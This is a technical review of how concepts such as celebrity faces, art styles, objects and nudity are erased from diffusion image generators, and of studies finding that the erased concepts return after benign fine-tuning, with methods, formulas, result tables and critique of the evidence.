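# Resurgence of erased concepts after benign fine-tuning of image generators

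## How concepts are erased from image generators

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the generator no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept might be a celebrity's face, a working artist's style, a class of objects, or nudity. Developers train image generators on billions of images scraped from the web, far more than anyone can vet, and often discover only afterwards that a model can produce unwanted content. Since October 2024, several research groups have found that an erased concept can return when someone trains the model further on harmless images that don't contain the concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this *concept resurgence* in *Unstable Unlearning*.

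A developer can also keep a concept out of the pictures by filtering the training data and training again from scratch. Stability AI did this for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its openly released image generator, which took about 150,000 hours of GPU time. The filtering only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, through two versions of the model. They counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. A developer can instead filter the output, but anyone who holds the code can delete the filter. Changing the weights themselves avoids this problem, and Gandikota and colleagues wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They were considering users who remove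 a filter, not users who continue training the weights.

### Noise prediction and cross-attention

Most erasure research concerns diffusion models, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 in particular. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, typically 50 or so. To train one, developers take a captioned image, compress it into a smaller array of numbers, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Training lowers the average squared error of that prediction:

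$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, $x_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by a network with weights $\theta$.

During training, developers replace some captions with an empty string so that the trained network can predict noise with a prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$, or without one, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. The difference between these predictions points roughly from "any image" towards "an image of what the prompt describes". During image generation, classifier-free guidance multiplies this difference by a factor greater than one, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Erasure uses the same difference with its sign reversed.

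The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word or word fragment into a vector, its embedding. Two matrices in each cross-attention layer, $W_k$ and $W_v$, then convert every embedding into a "key" and a "value". Each region of the unfinished image supplies a "query". The layer compares queries with keys to determine how strongly each word affects each region, then adds up the values in those proportions. Loosely, the key determines where a word acts and the value determines what it contributes. The rest of the network depends less on the wording. Gandikota and colleagues found that other layers contributed to the look of a car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word.

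### Training the model to steer away: ESD

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs no images, only the name of the concept. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen with the original weights $\theta^*$ and one whose weights $\theta$ will change. The trainable copy draws a partly denoised picture from a prompt naming the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt (call the result $\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon^*_{\text{none}}$), and the method combines the two into a target:

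$$\text{target} = \epsilon^*_{\text{none}} - \eta\,\big(\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{none}}\big)$$

Training pushes the trainable copy's prediction for the concept, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$, towards this target. The bracketed term is the direction towards the concept. ESD subtracts this term, scaled by $\eta$, whereas ordinary guidance adds it. The formula is derived from the goal of making an image less likely the higher the probability the original model gives that it matches the concept. A run took 1,000 steps.

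Variants of ESD differ in which weights they train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him while barely affecting other painters' styles. ESD-u trains all the other weights in the image network and erases the style itself, so features of Van Gogh's work also disappeared from other artists' styles. ESD's designers recommended ESD-u for nudity, which many prompts produce without mentioning it. Later tests disagreed on which variant removes nudity better. In *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) used prompts consisting of a country's name and the word "body", with $\eta$ at 3, and got nude images 43% of the time from ESD-u and 14% from ESD-x. Another group used the I2P prompts and got fewer nude images from ESD-u than from ESD-x. The prompts probably account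 for much of the difference, since those used by Kim, Jung and colleagues explicitly named the body.

ESD has a number of relatives. SDD, the method of Kim and colleagues, trains the prediction for the concept to equal the model's own no-prompt prediction, which is close to ESD with $\eta$ at zero, and keeps a slowly updated average of the weights as the final model. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two more, both of which add adversarial training, a search during erasure for inputs that still bring the concept out:

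- Receler trains against such adversarial prompts and penalises changes outside the part of the image where the concept appears.
- AdvUnlearn does its erasing in the text encoder in its most robust form, and penalises departures from the original model on a set of concepts to keep.

Researchers still use ESD for comparison. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes it among the baselines for flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models.

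### Solving for new weights: UCE and MACE

A closed-form edit skips training altogether and computes the new weights from a formula. In Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply one to the key and value matrices. The user picks a *mapping concept* for each concept to erase, a substitute to which the model should redirect the prompt. For the artist Kelly McKernan the substitute can be simply "art"; for nudity it is the empty prompt. The user also lists concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

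$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

In the first sum, $c_i$ is the embedding of a concept to erase and $c_i^*$ that of its mapping concept, so the name "Kelly McKernan" should now yield the key and value that "art" used to yield. The second sum asks that every preserved concept $c_j$ keep its old output. Both sums are quadratic in $W$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum:

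$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute and can handle many concepts at once. Image quality remained stable with up to about 100 artists erased but had collapsed by 500.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *MACE* that editing the concept's name isn't enough. The text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the embeddings of the other words also contain information about the puppy. When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

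MACE (mass concept erasure) therefore begins with the words *around* the concept. Its formula for the key matrix, with a matching one for values, is

$$\min_{W'_k}\ \sum_i \|W'_k e_i^{f} - W_k e_i^{g}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|W'_k e_i^{p} - W_k e_i^{p}\|^2$$

For example, if the prompt is "a portrait of Jennifer Aniston" and the mapping concept is "a person", then $e^f$ is the embedding of a word such as "portrait" in that prompt, and $e^g$ is the embedding of the same word after "a person" replaces the name. The vectors $e^p$ represent everything the edit should preserve, and by default they come from a broad sample of ordinary image captions. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets how heavily the edit is penalized for disturbing them. A small $\lambda_1$ lets the matrix move far from its original value to erase the concept, while a large one keeps it close to that value and weakens the erasure,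 because the penalty for almost any change outweighs the benefit.

The published UCE objective has no such weight on its preservation term, but people who run the method can usually adjust similar settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) lists separate scales for erasing and preserving, plus a $\lambda$ of 0.5. This $\lambda$ is the weight on a third, regularising term which, according to *Empty SPACE* (2026), helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the matrix inverse exists. Increasing $\lambda$ also keeps the model's weights near their starting values.

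MACE then targets the concept's name itself. For each concept, it generates eight images, marks where the concept appears in them, and trains for 50 steps to reduce the attention those regions give to the name. It trains only a small added matrix per concept (a LoRA), and a final closed-form calculation merges these matrices into the model's weights. This stage produces most of the erasure. In a test with 100 erased celebrities, a face detector recognised 96% of portraits from the original model, 68% after the earlier closed-form step alone, and 4% after the full procedure.

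RECE builds on UCE by alternating between a closed-form edit and a search for an embedding that still produces the concept. The next edit removes that embedding.

### Choosing which weights to train: SalUn

ESD-x, UCE and MACE pick their weights by location. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, let the data decide instead. They compute the gradient of the ordinary noise-prediction loss on images of the unwanted concept, which gives, for every weight, how sharply the loss would respond to a small change in it. Weights whose gradient is at least the median in size count as "salient" and become trainable; the other half stay frozen. Training then minimises

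$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

where $c$ is the concept to erase, $c'$ some other concept, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ the usual loss on images the model should still be able to draw. So a prompt for an airplane, say, ends up with the noise prediction that belongs to something else. The selection matters. When Fan and colleagues chose the trainable half at random, in a test on small images, the model could produce noise in place of the airplane and its pictures of other classes got worse.

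*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) introduces EraseDiff, which treats erasure as a constrained optimization problem. It makes the model perform as well as possible on the images to keep while holding the erasing loss at its minimum. *Scissorhands* (Jing Wu and Mehrtash Harandi, 2024) finds the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data, resets them, and retrains the model on the data to keep.

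Researchers developed nearly all of these designs on older models. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, judge that the training-based ones require too much computation for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They also point out that a closed-form edit leaves traces of the concept if it is weak and damages the images if it is strong. Their own method replaces a single layer between the text encoder and the image network.

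### What happens to a model after release

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For a diffusion model, it generally uses the same noise-prediction loss as the original training. At each step, the software computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights that way. The *learning rate* scales the move. These settings vary between papers. ESD's designers used a learning rate of 0.00001, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* reran their method at ten times that rate with a fifth of the steps.

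*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $D$, to a weight matrix $W$, so that the layer uses $W + BD$. If $W$ has 768 rows and 320 columns, it holds 245,760 numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 4, $B$ and $D$ together hold 4,352, and LoRA trains only those. Because this takes less memory and time, LoRA has become the most common way to fine-tune large diffusion models, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. Full fine-tuning tends to change the model more, other things being equal.

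People often fine-tune released models for ordinary reasons. Hardly anyone can afford to train a generator from scratch, but with an openly released model, a few dozen pictures are enough to add a character or house style that was missing from the original's training data. Developers also fine-tune models to improve them between versions. A model with an erased concept can be the starting point for any of this work, and the person who downloads it may not know about the erasure.

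*Benign fine-tuning* is further training on harmless data that doesn't contain the erased concept, by someone who isn't trying to restore it. This excludes attacks such as training the model on photographs of a celebrity whose face was erased, which would teach the model the face again. *Resurgence* is the return of an erased concept after later training. Other papers call it "revival", "re-emergence" or "fine-tuning jailbreaking", and often call erasure "unlearning".

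### Scoring the return of a concept

To measure resurgence, researchers prompt the model for the erased concept before and after fine-tuning, then evaluate each batch of images automatically, using a method that depends on the concept.

| Concept | Usual judge | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source face classifier | Share of portraits whose top match is the erased person |
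| Objects | CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, or a classifier trained on labelled photographs | Share of images assigned to the erased class |
| Artistic styles | CLIP score | Similarity between the image and the prompt |
| Nudity | NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts | Number of detections, or share of images with any |
| Violence, hate and similar content | Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images | Share of images flagged |

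On most of these measures, a low number means successful erasure, and a rise after fine-tuning means resurgence. Some papers reverse the scale. For example, the "unlearning accuracy" that Fan and colleagues report is the share of images their classifier does not assign to the erased class. The celebrity detector is among the most dependable of these tools, at least on the people researchers test. Lu and colleagues selected 200 celebrities whose Stable Diffusion 1.4 portraits it identified more than 99% of the time. Style is much harder to score, so Suriyakumar and colleagues at first left it out of their experiments.

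All these judges detect only that the concept is missing, which a model can achieve by drawing badly. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that a generator emitting pure noise would get a perfect erasure score. When they used SDD to erase unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model could no longer generate any images, and they dropped the result. Lu and colleagues found less obvious damage with ESD, which scored well at erasing celebrities but also produced fewer faces of any kind when prompted with their names. Careful papers therefore report a second score, on concepts the model should have kept.

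Totals also differ between papers. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any erasure, on the same 4,703 I2P prompts, the ESD paper reports a NudeNet count of 796 and the MACE paper reports 743. A before-and-after comparison is safest when the same group made both measurements with the same detector settings.

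## Experiments showing that erased concepts return

Two research groups showed that erased concepts return, using different concepts and different scoring methods. Suriyakumar and colleagues posted their first results, covering four erasure methods (ESD, SDD, UCE and MACE), on 10 October 2024, and added SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands in 2025. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues covered many of the same methods, but trained each model on one new concept after another and recorded when the erased concept came back.

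### A hundred erased celebrities

Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned each erased model on images of the same kind as the erased concept. For celebrities, they reused Lu and colleagues' MACE test and erased 100 people at once. The fine-tuning set had 250 generated images, 25 for each of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, Jimmy Carter and Kristen Stewart. They trained for 1,000 steps, using LoRA for most erasure methods. They used full fine-tuning for UCE because LoRA had brought nothing back.

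After erasure with ESD, the celebrity detector still recognised the erased person in 14% of portraits. After fine-tuning on 250 pictures of other people, it recognised them in 95%. Lu and colleagues had measured 96% for the original model on the same task, so fine-tuning undid nearly all of the erasure. With MACE, the share rose from 4% to 39%, and with UCE from 0.1% to 0.4%.

The other tasks followed the same pattern with different material:

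- For copyright, they erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on other characters, such as Simba and Gandalf. A model that answers questions about images, Molmo 7B-D, judged whether Iron Man was in the picture.
- For objects, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together. The fine-tuning set had five images each of eight other things, among them trout, roses and lobsters.
- For unsafe content, they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, then fine-tuned with I2P prompts that the Q16 classifier had never flagged in ten tries. The test prompts were ones it had flagged at least seven times in ten.

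The scores below are the share of images in which the judge found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning. All are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
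| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

Erased concepts show a large, clear return for ESD on three of the four tasks, and for MACE on celebrities. The other results in the table are less clear than the paper's description of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues report modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but its object score fell slightly, and its rise on unsafe content is smaller than the spread between seeds. The Iron Man scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 images per score, so ESD's rise from 0.000 to 0.100 would be about three images.

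The celebrity result for ESD also comes from the hardest version of the task. In tests that erased 1, 5, 10 or 100 people, resurgence after ESD grew with the number of people erased, but that number made no clear difference for SDD, MACE or UCE.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results for the methods tested on it. ESD's celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 and its unsafe-content score from 0.155 to 0.780, while UCE's celebrity score stayed below half a percent. The erased concept Iron Man didn't return at all after ESD.

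### Golf balls and Van Gogh

George and colleagues tested how much ordinary training an erasure could withstand. For each erased concept, they had the language model GPT-4o list ten others, ranging from closely related to nearly random. For the golf ball, the list ran from golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges to frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. For Van Gogh's style, it included Fauvism, Impressionism, Cubism and Surrealism. They then fine-tuned the erased model on these concepts one after another, using 50 images and eight epochs (passes through the images) for each and starting each new stage from the previous stage's weights.

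The group generated the images with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. An image of a golf tee often includes a golf ball, which would have spoiled the experiment. So the group told GPT-4o not to mention the erased concept in its prompts, added negative prompts (text describing what the generator should leave out), and used a classifier to discard any images that still showed the concept.

They scored each model on 100 images, five for each of 20 prompts, using the CLIP score and a classifier trained to report the share showing the erased concept. For the golf ball, they trained the classifier on 500 golf-ball images and 400 images of related things, so that it could tell a golf ball from a tennis ball. The *revival point* $k^*$ is the smallest number of fine-tuning concepts after which both scores pass a threshold:

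$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{CLIP}_k \ge \text{CLIP}_{\text{original}} - 0.02 \ \text{ and } \ \text{accuracy}_k \ge 0.3\}$$

A revival point of 4 means the erased concept returned after fine-tuning on the fourth of the ten concepts. Zero means the model passed the thresholds before any fine-tuning, so by this measure the erasure never worked. The table gives the classifier scores reported in *The Illusion of Unlearning* before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. The original model scored 0.98 on both golf balls and Van Gogh. Among the methods tested, Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the erased concept as a broader one, and SPM inserts small removable modules.

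| Method | Golf ball | Revival point | Van Gogh | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.00 → 0.54 | 4 | 0.08 → 0.44 | 5 |
| SalUn | 0.00 → 0.46 | 3 | 0.15 → 0.70 | 1 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 0.13 → 0.60 | 1 |
| MACE | 0.00 → 0.15 | none | – | – |
| UCE | 0.01 → 0.11 | none | 0.31 → 0.53 | 0 |
| Receler | 0.00 → 0.04 | none | 0.00 → 0.13 | none |
| SPM | 0.29 → 0.53 | 0 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0 |
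| Concept Ablation | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0 |

Each score is based on 100 images, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but a rise from 0 golf balls to 54 is too large to be chance. ESD and SalUn both start at zero here and end at around half the original model's score.

The revival point can miss signs that an erased concept has returned. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's nudity score from 0.16 to 0.70 after erasure with MACE, and from 0 to 0.61 after erasure with Receler. Both models count as never having revived because their CLIP scores stayed below the threshold of 0.30, ending at 0.23 for MACE and 0.28 for Receler. Either the models were again producing nudity in pictures that matched the prompts less closely than the original model's did, or the classifier was misjudging damaged images. Under either explanation, the lack of a revival point doesn't mean that the erasure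 was safe. The measure can also record a temporary return. ESD's Van Gogh model passed both thresholds after five concepts, but by the tenth its CLIP score had fallen below its threshold again.

#### Which concepts came first

*The Illusion of Unlearning* contradicts itself about the order of the ten concepts. It describes them in one place as ordered by increasing similarity to the erased concept, which would put piano keyboards first, and in another as ordered by increasing semantic distance from it, which would put golf clubs first.

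The order almost certainly starts with golf clubs. The passage about ascending similarity also describes a range from closely related concepts to distant ones, and the printed list runs in that direction. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) followed the same protocol in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and also understood the order as starting close to the erased concept and moving away.

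If the nearest concepts came first, the golf ball that ESD had erased returned after fine-tuning on golf-related concepts, probably clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf, and yoga mats and piano keyboards came too late to have caused the return. They also seem to have added little to it, since the classifier score was 0.34 after four concepts, 0.53 after seven and 0.54 after all ten. This run therefore gives little support to the abstract's claim that concepts revive "even with general or unrelated prompts".

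The concept "dog" followed a different pattern when it was erased with MACE. Its score was 0.17 after fine-tuning on seven concepts and 0.49 after ten, so most of the return came with the last three, which were the most distant from dogs. But the model had also had the most training by then, so this experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of more training.

### Erased objects in unrelated pictures

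Suriyakumar and colleagues also looked for *incidental resurgence*, where an erased object appears in response to a prompt for something else. In their example, MACE had erased automobiles from a model. The prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced an airplane before fine-tuning and a picture with a car in it afterwards.

This is very rare, but it would be worrying for anyone who deploys such a model, since ordinary users could see the erased content by accident. Across 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep, the group counted images that showed an erased object after fine-tuning but not before. The highest average rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images, for SDD with five objects erased, and the spread between runs was larger than that average. The rate for MACE was 0.3% to 0.4%. There were no such images with EraseDiff, SalUn or Scissorhands.

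Classifier errors may account for part of even these low rates. The count includes images that gained an erased object and ignores any that lost one, so random errors alone would produce a number above zero. ESD, whose erased objects came back almost completely when prompted for, had a rate of 0.02% with three objects erased and zero with five. UCE, whose objects hardly returned, had a rate of 0.37% with three. If incidental resurgence were a milder form of the main effect, ESD should have had the higher rate. The airplane picture shows that incidental resurgence can happen, but the counts don't establish that fine-tuning makes it common enough to matter.

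### Doubts and controls

Fine-tuning can't bring back a concept that was never erased. In the enlarged study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, SalUn's object score was 0.831 before any fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to undo. SDD had also erased little on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the detector still recognised 80% of "erased" celebrities. Incomplete erasure can also make a method look resistant to resurgence. UCE's unsafe-content score barely moved, from 0.649 to 0.670, but the test prompts were chosen for producing inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, so UCE probably hadn't removed much.

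A simple correction is to ask what share of the lost ability came back:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{original} - \text{before}}$$

If the original celebrity score is taken as 0.96, this gives about 99% for ESD, 38% for MACE and 0.3% for UCE. The figure for SDD is also about 100%, although it had erased less than half of the ability. The figure is 55% for the golf ball after ESD-u and 40% for Van Gogh. The main finding still clearly holds after the correction, because several of the largest returns followed erasures that had worked well.

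The same erasure method can also give different results for different groups. When Aladawi and colleagues erased the golf ball with UCE, their model still produced one 80% of the time, compared with 1% for George and colleagues. Aladawi's group suspects that the settings and the format of the text embeddings explain the difference. Their 2026 experiment did replicate the central finding that both the golf ball and Van Gogh's style return after erasure with ESD-u. The golf ball returned after only the first 50 fine-tuning images, whereas George and colleagues had needed four concepts, and Van Gogh's style returned after six concepts instead of five. The finding that erased concepts return is therefore more reliable than the exact point at which they do.

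The erased celebrities are unlikely to have been relearned from the fine-tuning images, since a model could not learn the face of Andrew Garfield, one of those who came back, from 25 pictures of Jimmy Carter. The case against relearning is weaker for the golf ball, because a filter can miss a small white ball in the grass, but the images were screened twice, so leakage on the necessary scale is unlikely. The case is weakest for style. One of the ten concepts used for fine-tuning after the erasure of Van Gogh was "Vivid and Expressive Landscape", and no classifier can cleanly separate such pictures from his, so some of the style's return may be ordinary learning.

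The celebrity faces returned without any general recovery of the model. Fine-tuning might have brought them back by repairing damage from erasure, since ESD, for example, does some damage to faces in general. Suriyakumar and colleagues checked for a general improvement by prompting for everyday objects before and after the celebrity fine-tuning. The pictures matched their prompts almost as closely as before, and a standard measure of image quality got slightly worse.

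The golf-ball experiment takes its CLIP threshold from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning images came from a better generator, and training on them could by itself raise a model's scores. Fine-tuning the original model in the same ten stages would show how much of the change is unrelated to erasure.

Most of the fine-tuning data that both papers call "unrelated" came from the same domain as the erased concept: other celebrities for a celebrity, other cartoon and film characters for Iron Man, and golf equipment for a golf ball. In the celebrity task, the training captions and test prompts also shared the wording "A portrait of" followed by a name. This could matter especially for MACE, which edits the words around the name, because fine-tuning on "A portrait of Jimmy Carter" directly retrains the word "portrait" that MACE had altered.

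The object task best addresses this doubt. Fine-tuning on 40 pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters, which have little in common with automobiles and ships, raised ESD's score from 0.192 to 0.990. So the data needn't be close to the erased concept, at least for ESD, the method that fares worst. Measuring how much closeness adds to the effect requires experiments that vary the data while holding the training fixed.

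Both studies tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one also tested 2.1. These models date from 2022 and are much smaller than current generators such as Flux, which also differ in design. The two studies don't show whether a concept erased from a newer model would return as readily.

The largest gap is that neither group tested a full-size generator that had never been trained on the concept, presumably because of the cost. The ideal control would be to train Stable Diffusion from scratch without any pictures of the 100 celebrities, fine-tune it on the same 250 images, and run the same test. If the faces did not appear, their return after ESD would have to come from something that erasure had left behind.

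*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) compared unlearning with retraining from scratch in image classifiers, which only label pictures and take far less compute to train than image generators. After trained classifiers unlearned a chosen set of examples, their accuracy on that set fell to around 50%. Further training on only the remaining data brought it back to nearly 100%, but a classifier retrained from scratch without the chosen examples stayed at 50%. The remaining data were therefore not enough to teach the missing examples, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept something that the retrained one never had. Fine-tuning a generator on new images is a different case, but one would expect erased concepts to return in the same way if the generator had also kept something of them.

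Suriyakumar and colleagues tried the comparison on a diffusion model, but only a toy one that generates single numbers. They trained it from scratch on a bell curve centred on −2, leaving out every number between −2 and −1 to represent the missing concept. The model still gave that interval a little probability, presumably because diffusion models tend to learn smooth distributions. Fine-tuning on a second bell curve, centred on −1 and with the same gap, increased this probability. So in principle a concept can appear after fine-tuning even if the model was never trained on it. But the toy model had training data on both sides of a narrow gap and could fill it by blending nearby values, and a particular person's face is much harder to produce that way.

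## First explanation: erasure leaves the concept in the weights

If an erased face returns after training on other people's portraits, the simplest explanation is that the model never lost the ability to draw it. On this view, erasure changes the weights slightly, which stops a prompt from producing the concept but leaves almost everything the model needs to draw it. Further training disturbs this small change, and the concept returns. Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed this in the first version of their paper, suggesting that erasure doesn't move the weights "far away" enough from their original values, so even modest fine-tuning tends to shift them back.

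The explanation makes two claims, one about what an erased model still contains and one about how far its weights have moved. One claim can be true without the other. For example, a developer could change a model's weights enormously without affecting the information it stores about Jennifer Aniston's face, if the changed weights play no part in generating images of her. Most of the experiments test only one of the claims.

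### Two tests on MACE

Suriyakumar and colleagues varied two settings of MACE and fine-tuned each erased model on images of the same kind as the erased concept. They worked with ten erased celebrities and, separately, with one erased object, the ship. Both settings affect how far MACE's closed-form step moves the cross-attention matrices. Solving that step for the change in the key matrix, $\Delta = W'_k - W_k$, gives

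$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W_k(e_i^{g} - e_i^{f})\,e_i^{fT}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i^{f}e_i^{fT} + \lambda_1\sum_i e_i^{p}e_i^{pT}\Big)^{-1}$$

Erasure changes the weights more when a word's embedding beside the celebrity's name ($e^f$) is further from its embedding beside the mapping concept ($e^g$), so a mapping concept unlike the celebrity should lead to a larger change. A larger preservation weight $\lambda_1$ generally makes the change smaller.

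As substitutes for the celebrities, the group tried "a female celebrity" or "a male celebrity", "a person" (the usual choice), and "an object". More faces returned with the celebrity substitutes than with the more generic ones, and "an object" nearly eliminated resurgence. For the ship, they compared "ground" (the usual choice) with "object", and the ship returned less with "ground".

According to the paper, more generic or unrelated substitutes reduce resurgence. But "object" is about as generic as a noun can be, and it did worse than "ground". Unrelatedness fits the results on both tasks better than genericness, though it is only a proxy for the quantity in the hypothesis, the distance between the old weights and the new ones.

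The pattern could also depend on whether the substitute describes the fine-tuning images, rather than on distance. In both tasks, the substitute that held up best was the one that did not describe them. The celebrity models were fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities, who are people but not objects. The ship model was fine-tuned on pictures of other objects, which "object" describes and "ground" doesn't. If MACE redirected Jennifer Aniston's prompt to "a female celebrity", then fine-tuning on portraits of female celebrities changes the output her prompt now produces. If it redirected her prompt to "an object", the same portraits may change that output little. Redirecting celebrities to "an object" and then fine-tuning on objects could distinguish between the two explanations. If distance is what matters, the erased faces should not return, because the weights will have moved just as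 far.

The test of $\lambda_1$ is cleaner because it varies the size of the edit while keeping the substitute and the fine-tuning data fixed. The group tried 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. When $\lambda_1$ exceeded 0.001, the detector recognised the erased celebrity in more than half of the images after fine-tuning. This is the paper's best single result for the small-change view. However, a high $\lambda_1$ also weakens the erasure, so some of those faces may have been there before fine-tuning. The relevant measure is therefore the increase in detections after fine-tuning at each setting.

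For the ship, $\lambda_1$ made no difference. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the mapping concept, "ground", which has so little to do with ships that the size of the edit no longer matters. That may be right, but it departs from their original hypothesis, under which a large $\lambda_1$ should hold the weights near their starting values whatever the substitute is, and the ship should then have come back. Another possible explanation is that objects erased with MACE hardly return anyway, so no setting could make much difference. Repeating the test with "object" as the ship's substitute, where more had returned, would help to decide between the two.

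LoRA and full fine-tuning brought back about the same amount of the erased concepts, which the group took as further support for this explanation. Full fine-tuning tends to change the weights more, so they concluded that the outcome depends mainly on the erasure. They later failed to restore anything with LoRA after erasure with UCE, which makes that conclusion harder to generalise.

### Why a redirected prompt might not stay redirected

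MACE and UCE both redirect a prompt to a substitute. *The Illusion of Unlearning* offers "preliminary insights" into why methods of this kind are unstable. As Aladawi and colleagues restate the paper's condition for revival, it involves the gradients of two losses: the loss that erasure minimised, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$, and the loss on the new images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$. One fine-tuning step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the erasing loss by approximately

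$$-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$$

When the product of the gradients is negative, this quantity is positive, and a step that improves the model on the new images also undoes some of the erasure. Aladawi and colleagues print the condition with the opposite sign, which appears to be a mistake, because with a positive product the same step would strengthen the erasure.

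For a redirecting method, the erasing loss measures the difference between what the model computes for the erased concept and what it computed for a substitute before erasure. *The Illusion of Unlearning* used "outdoor activity" as the substitute for "golf ball" with UCE, MACE and SPM. Erasure reduces this difference, but the fine-tuning loss has no term for it, so fine-tuning can increase it again without penalty.

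This is a sensible account of how a redirection can fail, but nothing in it is peculiar to redirection. Any method with an erasing loss faces the same problem, including ESD, which uses no substitute. The scores in the paper's supplement also suggest that ESD is the more fragile design:

| Erased concept | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.39 |
| Brad Pitt | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.33 | 0.03 → 0.54 |

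These are classifier scores before and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. The original Stable Diffusion scored 1.00 for Pikachu and 0.68 for Brad Pitt, so ESD's Brad Pitt score returned most of the way to its original level. Results for the redirected prompts also shifted, but less.

### What an erased model still contains

*From Dormant to Deleted* provides the best evidence that forgetting can be superficial, though it studied image classifiers. Further training raised accuracy on the forgotten examples in unlearned classifiers but not in one retrained from scratch.

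This comparison was possible because the researchers chose atypical examples. In the main test, they had the classifiers forget the 500 most atypical airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. A classifier will usually label a typical airplane picture correctly even if it has never seen it, because the picture resembles other airplanes, so accuracy on typical pictures can't be used to tell whether the classifier has forgotten them. Atypical airplanes have to be learned individually, so when the classifiers labeled them correctly again, it meant that information about those particular pictures had survived.

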